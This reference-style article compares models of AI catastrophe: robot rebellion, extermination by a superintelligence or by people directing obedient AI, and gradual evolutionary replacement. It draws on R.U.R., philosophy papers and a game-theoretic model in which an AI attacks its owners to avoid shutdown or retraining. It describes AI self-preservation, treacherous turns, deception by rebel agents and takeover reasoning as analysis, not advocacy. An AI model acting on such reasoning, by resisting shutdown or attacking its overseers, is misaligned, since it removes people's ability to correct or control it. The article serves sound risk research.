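# Robot rebellion compared with extermination by a superintelligence and replacement through evolution: three models of AI catastrophe

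## Three ways AI could end human control, and how to tell them apart

Robot rebellion, extermination by engineered harm and evolutionary replacement are three models of how artificial intelligence (AI) could end human control of the world. In a robot rebellion, AI systems join together against the people they serve because of how people treat them or what status people give them. In extermination by engineered harm, an AI, or a person using one, kills people on a vast scale with something designed for that purpose, such as a pathogen. In evolutionary replacement, AI systems that spread better become more common, take over more of the world's work and displace people, without anyone attacking them or planning it.

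In 2014, before today's AI systems existed, Sci Phi Journal's *Avoiding the A.I Apocalypse from Talking Philosophy* distinguished killer machines that exterminate people from machines that out-evolve them. People still use words like "takeover" for all three models, then argue without realizing they mean different ones. Someone who objects that software holds no grudges has a point against the rebellion model, but not against the other two.

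### What drives each one

In a rebellion, AIs act out of grievance, a motive that depends on past or present treatment and would weaken if the treatment improved. The rebels want to escape or avenge their servitude, as in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". An AI designed to want to serve would have no grievance about serving, though it might still be dangerous for other reasons.

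Engineered harm comes in two versions. In one, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every mental task) acts alone. The usual argument for expecting this starts from misalignment, a difference between the goals an AI pursues and those its makers or users want it to pursue. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, repeats a well-known example in which engineers tell an AI to make people happy and to measure success by counting smiles. The AI covers the universe with printed smiles, probably killing everyone in the process.

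The argument also relies on instrumental goals, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, which an AI seeks because they help with almost any other aim. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an AI devoted to smiles, one devoted to paperclips and a truly benevolent one would behave in nearly the same way early on, because each would first have to survive and gain power. People could then die because they might switch the AI off, or because it has a use for the land and materials they depend on. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares this to construction workers who wipe out ant colonies. The workers don't hate the ants, but they are more powerful and have different values.

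In the other version, people make the decisions and an obedient AI helps them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a robotics company at war with its government. The company secretly builds a pathogen, keeps the vaccine for its staff as a bargaining chip, and releases the pathogen when the fighting turns desperate. The bargaining fails and most people die within months. No machine disobeys anyone, so research that makes AI follow its users' orders more faithfully would not prevent this catastrophe.

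Evolutionary replacement, which the English writer Samuel Butler discussed in 1863, works through selection, the process by which variants that leave more copies become more common. Selection requires variants that differ, pass on their differences and spread at different rates, but it doesn't require anyone to intend the result. AI systems increasingly meet these conditions, according to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adds that people will at first decide which systems get computing resources, and so which families of related systems grow. This is a limited safeguard, because if every firm picks the system that costs least and interrupts people least, the firms together select for AI that works without people, whether or not any of them wants that. For humans, this process means gradual disempowerment,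 the step-by-step loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over human roles.

| | Robot rebellion | Engineered harm by a superintelligence | Engineered harm by people using an obedient AI | Evolutionary replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Grievance about treatment or status | Some other goal, with people in the way | Whatever the people want: victory, blackmail, extinction for its own sake | No shared motive; each buyer wants a cheaper or better system |
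| Number of actors | Many AI systems acting together | One AI, perhaps in many copies | A state, a company, a small group or one person | Many AI systems, firms and governments with no common plan |
| Speed | A slow build-up, then a sudden outbreak | Days to months once it acts | As fast as the weapon works | Years to generations |
| Killing | The aim if the rebels want revenge, a by-product if they want freedom | A by-product, or a means to the AI's goal | The aim | Absent, though people may die after losing income or land |
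| What would stop it | Better treatment, or AI with no grievance | Correcting its goals, or disabling it before it gains power | Stopping the people, or cutting off their access | Rules that bind all the competitors at once |

The speed row is the least reliable guide. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes a quick, overt takeover from an accumulative loss of control, in which damage builds up until some event triggers the loss. Replacement doesn't belong only to the slow kind, because estimates of its speed range widely. Turchin and Denkenberger think a gradual decline could make people an endangered species in about a hundred years, whereas Critch and Tsimerman describe a scenario in which humanoid robots become common in 2027 and overtake people in almost all remaining work soon after 2030.

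### Two questions for sorting cases

Two questions do better than speed. They are this reference's own device, and later sections reuse them.

1. Would the AI act the same if people treated it well? If so, it is not a rebellion.
2. Would the outcome still come if someone removed any one system? If so, it is replacement.

Suppose an AI resists being shut down, but stops after its owners promise never to shut it down. It may have had a grievance that the kinder treatment resolved, or it may have wanted to stay on only as a means to some other goal. The promise would end the resistance in either case, because it both treats the AI better and improves its chances of achieving its goal. A fair test would change the AI's treatment without changing those chances. For example, its owners could lighten its work but keep the off switch. This test may be impossible if the AI objects to being owned,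 since freeing it would both treat it better and give it more power to pursue any goal.

The second question only makes sense after the first has ruled out a rebellion, because a revolt of ten thousand robots would survive the loss of any one robot. "One system" means everything that acts on a single plan, so a superintelligence running on a thousand servers counts as one system, and so does an obedient AI together with the people giving it orders. The question covers only the process already under way. If engineers shut down a murderous superintelligence and a rival company builds another a year later, the second counts as a separate case of engineered harm.

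### Refusing an order is not a revolt

A small field of computer science studies "rebel agents", a name that makes them sound more rebellious than they are. *R-HTN* (2026), which describes planning software that departs from a user's commands when they would break a standing directive, traces the term to a 2014 paper by Coman and Muñoz-Avila. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition, which is roughly an agent that may refuse a goal, a plan or part of a plan that it judges to conflict with its own motivation.

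The examples in this literature are mild. A guide dog will not lead its owner in front of a car, a nurse robot ignores a request for water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest, and an office assistant will not send phishing emails. Slavkovik and colleagues want every such refusal to come with reasons. Under their proposal, a user who accepts liability could overrule a refusal made on ethical or legal grounds, but not one that protects bystanders, who never agreed to the risk. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) goes further and builds morality into the agents' planning. In its experiments, which used a small simulated search-and-rescue task, agents with different moral rules rebelled in substantially different ways.

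*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) ranks agents from level 0, with no autonomy, to level 5, with full autonomy, and describes what disobedience would mean at each level. At level 4, a warehouse robot might break through its own fence to carry explosive materials away from a fire. It has broken a rule but is still doing its job. Disobedience doesn't mean rejecting the whole mission until level 5.

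In the sense used here, a revolt takes several systems acting together against the arrangement under which they serve, because of how people treat them. An agent that drops its mission would not meet this definition, and it could do so because it judged the mission pointless or had found a better way to get resources. An observer also can't rely on the reason the agent gives. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) discusses agents that produce narratives to justify their rebellion, "either sincerely or deceptively".

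### A worked example: the ports stop taking orders

Suppose AI systems run a country's ports. They assign berths, drive the cranes and release the cargo. One morning they stop taking orders from the port authority.

An investigator would first consider the mundane explanations. A crane may have refused to lift a load over workers, in which case the log should show one order, one reason for refusing it, and normal service once the workers moved. Or the software may be broken. In *Sci-Fi AI*, LaBossiere calls the large-scale version of this the "bug apocalypse", which involves neither revolt nor intent.

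If the systems are working and the refusals cover everything, the investigator next needs to find out whose orders they are following. Stolen credentials, or a new operator account issuing commands, would mean that the systems never stopped obeying orders but now take them from someone else, so the case belongs with people using an obedient AI. A blockade is far from extermination, so to call it engineered harm the investigator would need evidence of a means of mass killing, such as laboratory equipment that left the port under false papers, or a hold on vaccines during an outbreak that the same people had started.

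If no human is behind the stoppage, the treatment of the systems matters, and in a country with many ports it can be compared across terminals. If the systems stopped work at the terminals where operators had overloaded them or wiped their memories, but not at the others, and resumed when conditions improved, that would be good evidence of a rebellion. A list of demands would be much weaker evidence, because a language model can take on a character it learned from its training data, which contain plenty of rebellious robots. In the scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, many robots argue fervently for their own sentience because people trained or asked them to.

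If treatment made no difference, the investigator would look for a common source, checking whether the port systems take instructions from one AI or share a plan that appears in their messages, and whether service returns when engineers isolate that AI. If both are true, the evidence suggests a single system pursuing a goal of its own, and the investigator would look again at the cargo records for what that goal requires.

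The replacement version would be the strangest to investigate, because there might be no incident. Over ten years, the ports handed scheduling to software that deals directly with the shipping lines' software. Ports that waited for human approval were slower and lost traffic. The staff who knew how to run a terminal by hand retired. Human orders still arrive but go to the back of a queue that never clears, and somebody happened to notice this "one morning". If the authority switches off one supplier's system, the next supplier's will behave the same way because the same customers chose it. It can hardly switch off every system. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that once power, transport and food production depend on computers, turning the computers off leaves people without food, heating and medication.

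The facts might also fit two models at once. Ten years of replacement could make it possible for one misaligned system to seize all the ports.

### Where the three models sit in published classifications

LaBossiere, a philosopher, sorts scenarios mostly by motive and by who is in control. *Sci-Fi AI* gives fictional rebellions two motives, mistreatment and fear. In the fearful kind, a military AI decides that its creators are a threat and strikes first. By the first question above, this is usually not a rebellion, since an AI that wants to survive could make the same calculation however well its creators had treated it. LaBossiere also separates out the case where AI weapons stay under their owners' control and people use them on other people. A lone super-AI that turns on humanity is harder to classify. The 2014 text in Sci Phi Journal counts it as another form of rebellion, but whether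 it is one depends on why the AI turned.

Turchin and Denkenberger classify AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by where the agency lies: in people, in the AI, in the relation between them, in many agents at once, or nowhere. Their scheme easily covers extermination by a superintelligence and harm by an AI that serves malevolent people. It has separate entries for gradual replacement by robots and for an automated economy that pushes people out through market forces. It has no category for an AI that rebels out of grievance. They do use the word "revolt" for the treacherous turn, when an AI that had cooperated moves against its makers, but the motives they give are survival and power. They also point out that an AI that works with its owners has an advantage over one that must hide, so the most likely route to a takeover may be an AI that helps its owners gain power until very late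 and only then turns on them. That case is hard to classify because it would start as people using an obedient AI and end as a superintelligence acting alone.

Critch and Tsimerman classify scenarios first by whether anyone intended to kill, and then by whether the intent belonged to states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the earliest one, starting with unintentional killing. Their unintentional scenario is a replacement story in which solar panels take over farmland and people starve. It includes some deliberate killing, because machines kill violent protesters "as pests". Robots in this scenario win legal rights, join unions and are treated well by people, but humanity still dies out. The taxonomy does not sort scenarios by motive, so a rebellion would fall under intentional killing by AI, as would extermination by a superintelligence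 with no grievance. It also excludes extinction through falling birth rates, and therefore the quietest forms of replacement.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) classifies expert opinions instead of events, by how fast the experts expect AI to progress and whether they think people can keep control of it. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will control it and could use it to disarm everyone else. This is close to the obedient-AI version of engineered harm, though its proponents need not expect mass killing. The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control, whether through a sudden hostile takeover or a gradual handover, so it combines two models that this report treats separately. The replacement doctrine differs from this report's model of replacement through evolution, because it holds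 that AI will take over many or even all jobs while civilization carries on. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge, expecting the first builder to keep control but still taking seriously the risk of catastrophe if it does not.

Researchers also use the term "loss of control", but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that existing definitions cover different ranges of outcomes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a common distinction from the International AI Safety Report between active loss of control, where AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, where people delegate important decisions to them because of competition or trust. Rebellion and extermination by a hostile superintelligence are active, while replacement is mostly passive. People who kill with an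 obedient AI have not lost control of it, so a risk assessment limited to loss of control will not cover such killings.

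## The argument that machines made to serve would revolt

The robot rebellion began as the plot of a play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which came out in Czech in 1920 and in English three years later (Čapek, 1923). In it, an island factory makes artificial workers from a substance resembling living tissue and ships them all over the world. Mistreatment explains less of the workers' revolt than one might expect.

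### What happens in R.U.R.

The robots are made for cheap labour. An engineer known as young Rossum studied human anatomy and left out whatever a worker doesn't need, such as the ability to feel happy or play the piano, which doesn't help with weaving or counting. The resulting robot costs $150, replaces two and a half workmen, and is highly intelligent but wants nothing. Sulla, a robot typist who knows four languages, would let the staff cut her open. When a visitor named Helena Glory proposes paying the robots, the head of their training asks what they would buy, since nothing pleases them. The general manager, Domin, even lets missionaries and anarchists preach to the robots, who remember every word but don't act on it.

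The name "robot" fits a machine made to serve. *Prove You're Not a Robot* (Bolton, 2024) connects it with *robota*, a Czech word for hard or unwilling work that also covered the days of labour serfs owed their lords. Six months before his play *R.U.R.* came out, Čapek wrote in a book review that machines were "slaves of iron" that had made human slaves unnecessary.

Preaching had no effect on robots that wanted nothing. The revolt comes ten years later, after a change in their design. Helena, by then married to Domin, had asked the factory's physiologist, Dr. Gall, to give the robots souls, because she thought that more human robots would not hate people. Gall couldn't make souls, but he secretly made a few hundred robots more irritable, and those robots can hate. The characters disagree about whether this caused the revolt. Gall is sure it did, but Busman, the business manager, works out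 that Gall altered only one robot in a million. He blames the number of robots, which grew because customers kept ordering them. Bolton points out that Čapek never settles how much of the change came from Gall and how much from the robots' own development.

The robots' leaders complain about their status and hardly ever about their treatment. Radius, one of the robots Gall altered, has been treated well. He has a better brain than any person's and a post in the library, and after he smashes some statues, Helena writes a note to save him from the stamping mill, where the factory destroys faulty robots. He tells her that he doesn't want a master and that people only give orders, while robots can do everything. When she offers the idea of putting him in charge of other robots, he says he wants to be master over people. In their manifesto, the robots call people parasites and order each other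 to kill them all, spare the factories and go back to work, without asking for rest or pay.

Freedom might have satisfied Radius's wish to have no master, but better treatment would not have satisfied his wish to rule. A year later, Radius tells the last human alive that anyone who wants to be human must kill and dominate, and tells him to read history.

But people had stopped having children well before the robots' manifesto. Gall tells Helena that the factory makes so many robots that people are becoming superfluous. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want robot armies, and manufacturers want robot labour. Nobody dares to propose stopping production, because robots are too convenient and the public would stone anyone who tried. This is evolutionary replacement, and it begins while nearly all the robots are still docile. Without the revolt,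 humanity would probably still have died out, but more slowly. Newspapers in the play also report that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians, apparently on their commander's orders, which is mass killing by people using obedient machines.

A play can't show that real machines would revolt, so anyone who expects a revolt needs an argument for it. Čapek told his critics that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to a web introduction that shares the play's title, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

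### LaBossiere's argument

LaBossiere offers one, which runs roughly as follows.

1. The dream of AI research is a machine that equals or surpasses people.
2. Such a machine would seem to have the moral status of a person, meaning that it would matter for its own sake as much as a person does. Presumably it would know this.
3. The commercial reason to build it is to own it and its labour. If firms had to give it pay and time off, they would have less reason to build it.
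4. People whom others owned and exploited have revolted.
5. So machines in the same position would probably revolt if they could.

The argument mixes a moral claim with a prediction, but moral status wouldn't by itself make a machine revolt. A machine with no inner life could act on a belief that people had wronged it, and one with full moral status might not mind serving. Moral status matters more to whether a revolt would be justified. LaBossiere thinks a revolt could be justified but worries about collective guilt, since rebels who killed indiscriminately would punish people who had never owned a machine.

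The prediction of revolt assumes that the machines have interests of their own, are aware of their status, believe things could be otherwise, and have the means to act together.

A machine without interests of its own loses nothing by serving. *Robots Should Be Slaves* challenges the argument by claiming that a robot can be a servant without being a person. Its title uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own", not "people you own". If a machine could do everything a person does at work without having interests, LaBossiere's move from equal ability to equal moral status would fail. This objection depends largely on whether human-level ability brings consciousness. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, thinks that nobody can rule this out, because prominent theories tie consciousness to kinds of information processing that future AIs might have.

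Awareness of status is easier to acquire. An AI that learns from human writing will encounter the idea of slavery many times, though it might not apply the idea to itself. It would also have to believe that its position could change. Enslaved people could see free people around them, and many remembered being free. A machine built to serve has no memory of being free, but it could imagine a different arrangement or hear about one from a sympathetic human, as the robots in *R.U.R.* do.

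Machines need to communicate to act together, and they usually need some control over physical things. Čapek has the rebels seize firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. Domin, who at first believes the revolt has failed, plans to prevent another by building a factory in every country, each making robots of a different colour and language, and stirring up hatred between them. The plan is cruel, but it addresses the right assumption, that the robots can act together. Real AI systems could be harder to divide, because many copies of one model may reason alike, but they could also be easier to watch if their owners can read the messages between them.

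### Must a capable mind resent servitude?

The prediction is weakest where it moves from people to machines. Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* suggests that this step feels natural because people feel guilty at the thought of a new form of slavery, and their guilt makes them fear that miserable robots will revolt violently. The fear may still be correct, but if it comes from guilt, a century of stories about vengeful robots is poor evidence of how robots would behave.

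People resent servitude for reasons that a machine may not share. An enslaved person wants rest, a family and a say over their own life, and slavery frustrates those wants without removing them. But the makers of a machine have some influence over what it wants.

Intelligence alone wouldn't make a machine want to revolt, because intelligence is the ability to work out how to reach goals and doesn't determine what those goals are. The orthogonality thesis in philosophy holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. If it is right, a machine far more intelligent than us could want only to fold our laundry, and would serve us willingly.

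Engineers might fail to produce such a mind even though it is possible. Developers shape the goals of today's AI systems through training rather than writing them by hand, and they train the systems partly on human writing, which includes many accounts of people who hated serving. A model might pick up that attitude, or play a rebellious character without having any interests of its own. We can't determine how often this happens from theory, which is one reason to look at the experiments on overwork described later.

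LaBossiere considers two safeguards: building rules into the AI, like the three laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and designing it without resentment or the desire to be free. He warns that either could fail, and that an AI that overcame its restrictions might be more hostile than one that never had them. The worry is reasonable for rules, because an AI that wants to leave but has a rule against leaving has a reason to look for loopholes and something to resent once it finds one. It is less convincing for desires, because an AI that wants only to serve has no suppressed desire for freedom to be angry about. The more likely problem is a design that only partly works, leaving the AI with a few wants of its own and no approved way to pursue them.

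### Would it be wrong to make willing servants?

Petersen defends making robot servants. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' summary, he argues that robots could be persons in the full moral sense and that people could still design them as dedicated servants.

Bales argues against making willing servants, and he chooses a case where that is hard to do. His imagined servants are about as intelligent as people, happy in their work and free to leave, and they never do anything immoral. They come into existence wanting only to serve, so nobody has overwritten any earlier desires. They would serve even if nobody owned or forced them, so two of the usual objections to slavery do not apply. He still thinks that making them impairs their autonomy, roughly their ability to govern themselves.

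Bales's case begins with the AI servant's goals, which all come from what humans want. It vacuums because a human wants a clean room and cooks because a human wants to eat. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She seems to lack self-respect, and unlike the AI, she must have at least some wishes of her own.

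Bales then turns to how the servants came to want to serve. In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotizes Beth, an easygoing academic, to make her as industrious as Ann. The two now have much the same psychology, yet only Ann seems autonomous, so autonomy must depend partly on where a desire came from. Bales answers the objection that everybody's desires have outside causes by arguing that people can shed many of their desires and develop new ones, whereas an AI that wants only to serve has nothing that could move it to change. He puts more weight on respect. Someone who creates a mind to satisfy their own wishes treats it as a tool, whereas parents can have a child without doing so.

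Petersen has pointed out that people bred labradors to enjoy fetching, apparently without wronging them. Bales answers that labradors want many things that have nothing to do with us, and often want to keep fetching after their owners want to stop.

A better defence is that the servants would otherwise never exist. An AI with other desires would be a different individual, so a happy servant can't complain that its makers left it worse off. If an act can be wrong only when it makes someone worse off, and nobody else suffers, then making the servant isn't wrong. Bales rejects that principle. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something he thinks is healthier while she is away from the table may act wrongly even if she ends up no worse off. Bales also borrows a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. This seems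 wrong even if the child's life is better than no life at all.

The restaurant case refutes the principle, but it doesn't show that making willing servants is wrong. The husband overrode a wish his wife already had, whereas the servant had no wishes until its makers chose them. The enslaved child is more like the servant, since it wouldn't otherwise exist either. But the child will presumably grow up wanting things that slavery denies it, and the servant won't. Someone could therefore agree with Bales about both cases and still see nothing wrong with making willing servants.

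The disagreement is about what autonomy is. If autonomy means acting on desires that one endorses, the servants have it. Bales assumes that it also depends on a person's relationships and history, which he admits is controversial. He also worries that he may be anthropomorphizing, and that autonomy might matter only because of something in human psychology or culture. He concludes that there are strong moral reasons against making willing servants, but that other considerations could outweigh them.

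### Safe is not the same as right

Whether willing servants would be safe is a separate question from whether making them wrongs them. If Bales is right, it does wrong them, but they still won't revolt over it. They could be dangerous even if Petersen is right, because they might serve a murderer as gladly as anyone else. Bales excludes this by stipulating that his servants act morally, but engineers can't make an AI behave well by stipulating that it does. An AI that wants only to serve might also resist being switched off, because it can't serve while it is off. And servants who need no wages would undercut human workers, as the robots in *R.U.R.* do while they are still docile.

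Safety and respect can also conflict. On Mele's account, makers could ensure that an AI serves people to some extent and still respect its autonomy if it also had a wider range of desires, many of which it could drop. But an AI would need those extra desires to have a grievance. An AI that likes composing music, for example, can resent a schedule that leaves no time for it. Bales points out that developers will be reluctant to add such desires, because an AI that pursues only what people want is less likely to harm them. Developers could instead avoid the conflict by building AI without moral status, but nobody has a reliable test for it.

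| Design | Grievance about serving | Wrong to make it? | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person-like AI that serves against its will | Likely | Yes, on most views | Revolt |
| A willing servant with moral status | None, if the design works | Bales thinks so, Petersen doesn't | Bad orders, mistaken goals, displaced workers |
| An AI that serves but also has wants of its own | Possible | Perhaps not | Conflict over its other wants |
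| A machine without moral status | None, though it might imitate one | No | Bad orders, mistaken goals, displaced workers |

### Machines that strike out of fear

War machines in fiction often turn on people out of fear, the other motive LaBossiere finds in such stories. One of his examples is Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953), in which the United Nations uses killer robots called claws against the Soviet Union, and the claws become sentient and turn on their creators. The claws are also dangerous in a cruder way, because they spare only soldiers who wear an identifying device and treat everyone else as an enemy.

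Pay, rest and recognition can remedy an AI's grievances but not its fear. To calm a frightened AI, its owners need to show that they won't attack it or ensure that it would gain nothing by striking first. They could promise never to switch it off, but they would have to make the promise believable, and keeping it would remove their own protection against a dangerous machine. The next section discusses a model of such bargains, including legal rights for AI. Reassurance doesn't remedy grievances either, since a servant certain that it will never die might still resent having to serve forever.

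A measure that addresses one motive for revolt can make the other more dangerous. Tighter control over an AI that resents serving gives it something to fear. Giving a frightened AI its own power supply and defences might calm it, but if it also had a grievance, it could use them to revolt.

LaBossiere doubts that a military AI would conclude that its creators were the threat, especially after they had given it control of much of their military. He thinks it would more likely fear being destroyed in a war with another country. He speculates that it might then cooperate with foreign AI systems to end war, perhaps by ending humanity, or join an arms race and treat its humans as part of its forces.

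Keeping weapons away from AI would help against both motives, because it would remove the means to revolt. LaBossiere expects governments to find this difficult. A robot aircraft needs no cockpit and can carry more fuel or weapons, so a country that does without such machines falls behind. Governments try to limit nuclear and chemical arms, but they may see less need to restrict a robot tank because it is still a tank. In *R.U.R.*, people also armed the robots, first to fight workers who were smashing robots, and governments then turned the robots into soldiers.

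### How likely is a revolt?

LaBossiere finds a rebellion plausible if "true AI" is possible, but judges it far less likely than nuclear war, environmental collapse or social collapse. He compares worrying about it to worrying about sharks while swimming in a lake. He gives no probabilities. The best support for his judgement is his point that people are much more likely to use AI weapons on each other, or to lose control of them through hacking or error, than to face a pre-emptive strike by their own AI.

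That point is sound, because people could fight a war with obedient machines even if all four assumptions behind a revolt were false. If each assumption had an even chance of being true, for example, and they were independent, the chance of all four holding, as a revolt requires, would be one in sixteen. But the assumptions aren't independent, since an AI with interests of its own would be more likely to notice its status and imagine a better one. With the same even odds, the combined chance would therefore be higher than one in sixteen, though no higher than the chance of the least likely assumption.

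The shark comparison is less persuasive because swimmers don't determine whether a lake has sharks, whereas developers influence the goals of AI systems, and people decide how to treat those systems and whether to arm them. By LaBossiere's own argument, the danger would grow if companies built machines equal to people and then insisted on owning them.

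## A model of conflict between AI systems and their owners

An AI could turn on its owners without resenting them if it expected them to switch it off and thought it might win. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, build a mathematical model of this conflict and argue that the law makes the danger worse by treating AI systems as property.

The AI in the model has goals that differ somewhat from its owners' goals, and it can plan around what others will do. It also has "moderate power", meaning it could either win or lose a fight with humanity. It doesn't have to be conscious or dislike serving. An AI that wanted exactly what its owner wanted would fall outside the model, because the two would have nothing to fight about.

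An owner can have an ordinary business reason to switch off or retrain an AI. If the AI's goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent, for example, it is worth much less than a replacement with an overlap of 80 per cent. Being switched off or retrained would stop the AI from reaching its goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the courts and the police will side with the owner, so the AI has to plan for a fight with everyone who might enforce the owner's rights. The company keeps the profit from replacing the AI but shares the risk of retaliation with the public.

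### Why each side attacks

The model is a game with two players, AIs and people, who each choose whether to attack the other or ignore it. Attacking means trying to permanently end the other side's ability to pursue its goals. For people, this includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. Any attack is all-out, because a limited one would invite a devastating counterattack. The numbers below show how much of what it wants each side gets, with the AI's payoff first.

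| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 if it attacks too and 0 if it doesn't. If people leave the AI alone, it gets 3,000 if it leaves them alone and 5,000 if it attacks, because it can then use the resources they would have used. The AI should therefore attack in both cases. The payoffs are symmetrical, so the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

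Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept quiet. Mutual attack is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices where neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual peace is not an equilibrium, because either side could gain 2,000 by attacking.

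The AI has two motives here, fear of getting 0 and hope of getting 5,000. A believable promise never to switch it off would not be enough, because it would remove only the fear. An AI certain that people would never attack it would still prefer 5,000 to 3,000.

Threats of punishment don't deter the AI from attacking either. If it wins, nobody is left to punish it. If it loses, people will destroy it or rewrite its goals, but it expects them to do that even if it doesn't attack. A fine or a prison sentence can't make its position any worse.

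This result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. Each side must get more from attacking a peaceful opponent than from peace, more from peace than from mutual war, and more from mutual war than from being the only one not to attack. Salib and Goldstein think this order is plausible, but they acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. If good defences kept the AI's payoff from attacking people below the 3,000 it gets from peace, and people also got less than 3,000 from attacking a peaceful AI, peace would be an equilibrium without any new rights.

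### Why basic protections are fragile

One reform would protect AIs from the worst treatment, for example by banning owners from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent. Owners could still make the AI work almost entirely for their benefit. In this version of the game, people choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying.

| | People exploit | People ignore |
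|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

If people exploit the AI, it gets 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by attacking. If the AI obeys, people get 3,500 by exploiting it and only 3,000 by ignoring it. Neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, so this is an equilibrium, and the only one. The peace is uncomfortable because it depends on exploitation. If people stopped exploiting the AI, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

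In the first game, people who attacked a peaceful AI got 5,000 and the AI got nothing. The protections move 1,500 of that 5,000 to the AI. Any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 would work, since the AI must get more than the 1,000 it could win by fighting, and people must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AI.

Salib and Goldstein then reduce the payoff for a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 3,999. The first game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the protections can no longer bring peace. If the transfer is more than 1,000, people keep less than 2,999 and would rather ignore the AI, which then does better by attacking. If the transfer is less than 1,000, the AI does better by fighting from the start. No transfer works because the two sides together need more than 4,000 and have only 3,999 to share. Nobody could measure such payoffs precisely enough in advance to know which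 of the two games people were in.

The AI also has to believe that the protections will last. Every improvement in its position leaves people worse off in some way, so they always have a reason to weaken or repeal the protections. An AI that expects a repeal should attack before it happens, because the repeal would return both sides to the first game. If the AI is becoming more powerful, people also have a reason to strike while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens.

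### Why trade changes the incentives

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue anyone who wrongfully harms them. The right to make contracts matters most, but it would be of little use if an owner could seize the AI's earnings or threaten to destroy the AI during negotiations.

Nobody could enforce the obvious contract, a peace treaty between AIs and people. If one side broke the treaty and won the war, there might be no court left, or nobody left to bring a case. Smaller contracts don't have this problem. Suppose an AI agrees to design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. If its customers take the vaccine and refuse to provide the computing time, the AI can sue them, because the courts still exist.

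Without a court, even this small deal is a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, each side gets 3 from an honest exchange and 1 from no exchange. If one side cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word.

A gain of 3 looks trivial next to the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends the game, whereas the two sides can trade again the next day. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001. The game then looks like this:

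| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

These rights are also more credible than basic protections. Both sides gain from a trade because each receives something it values more than what it gives up, so people who repealed the AI's right to trade would lose their own future gains.

The paper's appendix uses smaller numbers to show the same effect in three rounds. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings 10, mutual attack brings each side 2, and every round of honest trade adds 4. Three rounds of trade bring 12, which is more than 10, so trading throughout is an equilibrium. This assumes that an attacker ends up with 10 in total whenever it attacks. If it could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18, and cooperation would collapse. This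 matters less if nobody knows which round will be the last, because an attacker then always gives up a long run of future trades. Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation depends on the game having no fixed end.

The result also depends on the AI's patience. Their model treats distant future trades as worth as much as present ones, and they say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the AI is patient enough. If it valued each trade 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000 to it, so it would rather have 5,000 at once. Very frequent trade would help, because the AI would wait less time between gains.

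Trade doesn't remove the danger completely. In the last table, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because an AI that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and 0 by trading. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

The more likely the AI thinks people are to attack, the more trade has to be worth for the AI to choose peace. If it thinks people are equally likely to attack or to trade, attacking is worth 3,000 on average, so peaceful trade has to be worth more than 6,000, or 2,000 trades instead of 1,667. If it thinks the chance of attack is 90 per cent, trade has to be worth more than 14,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would help by showing them that people intend to cooperate.

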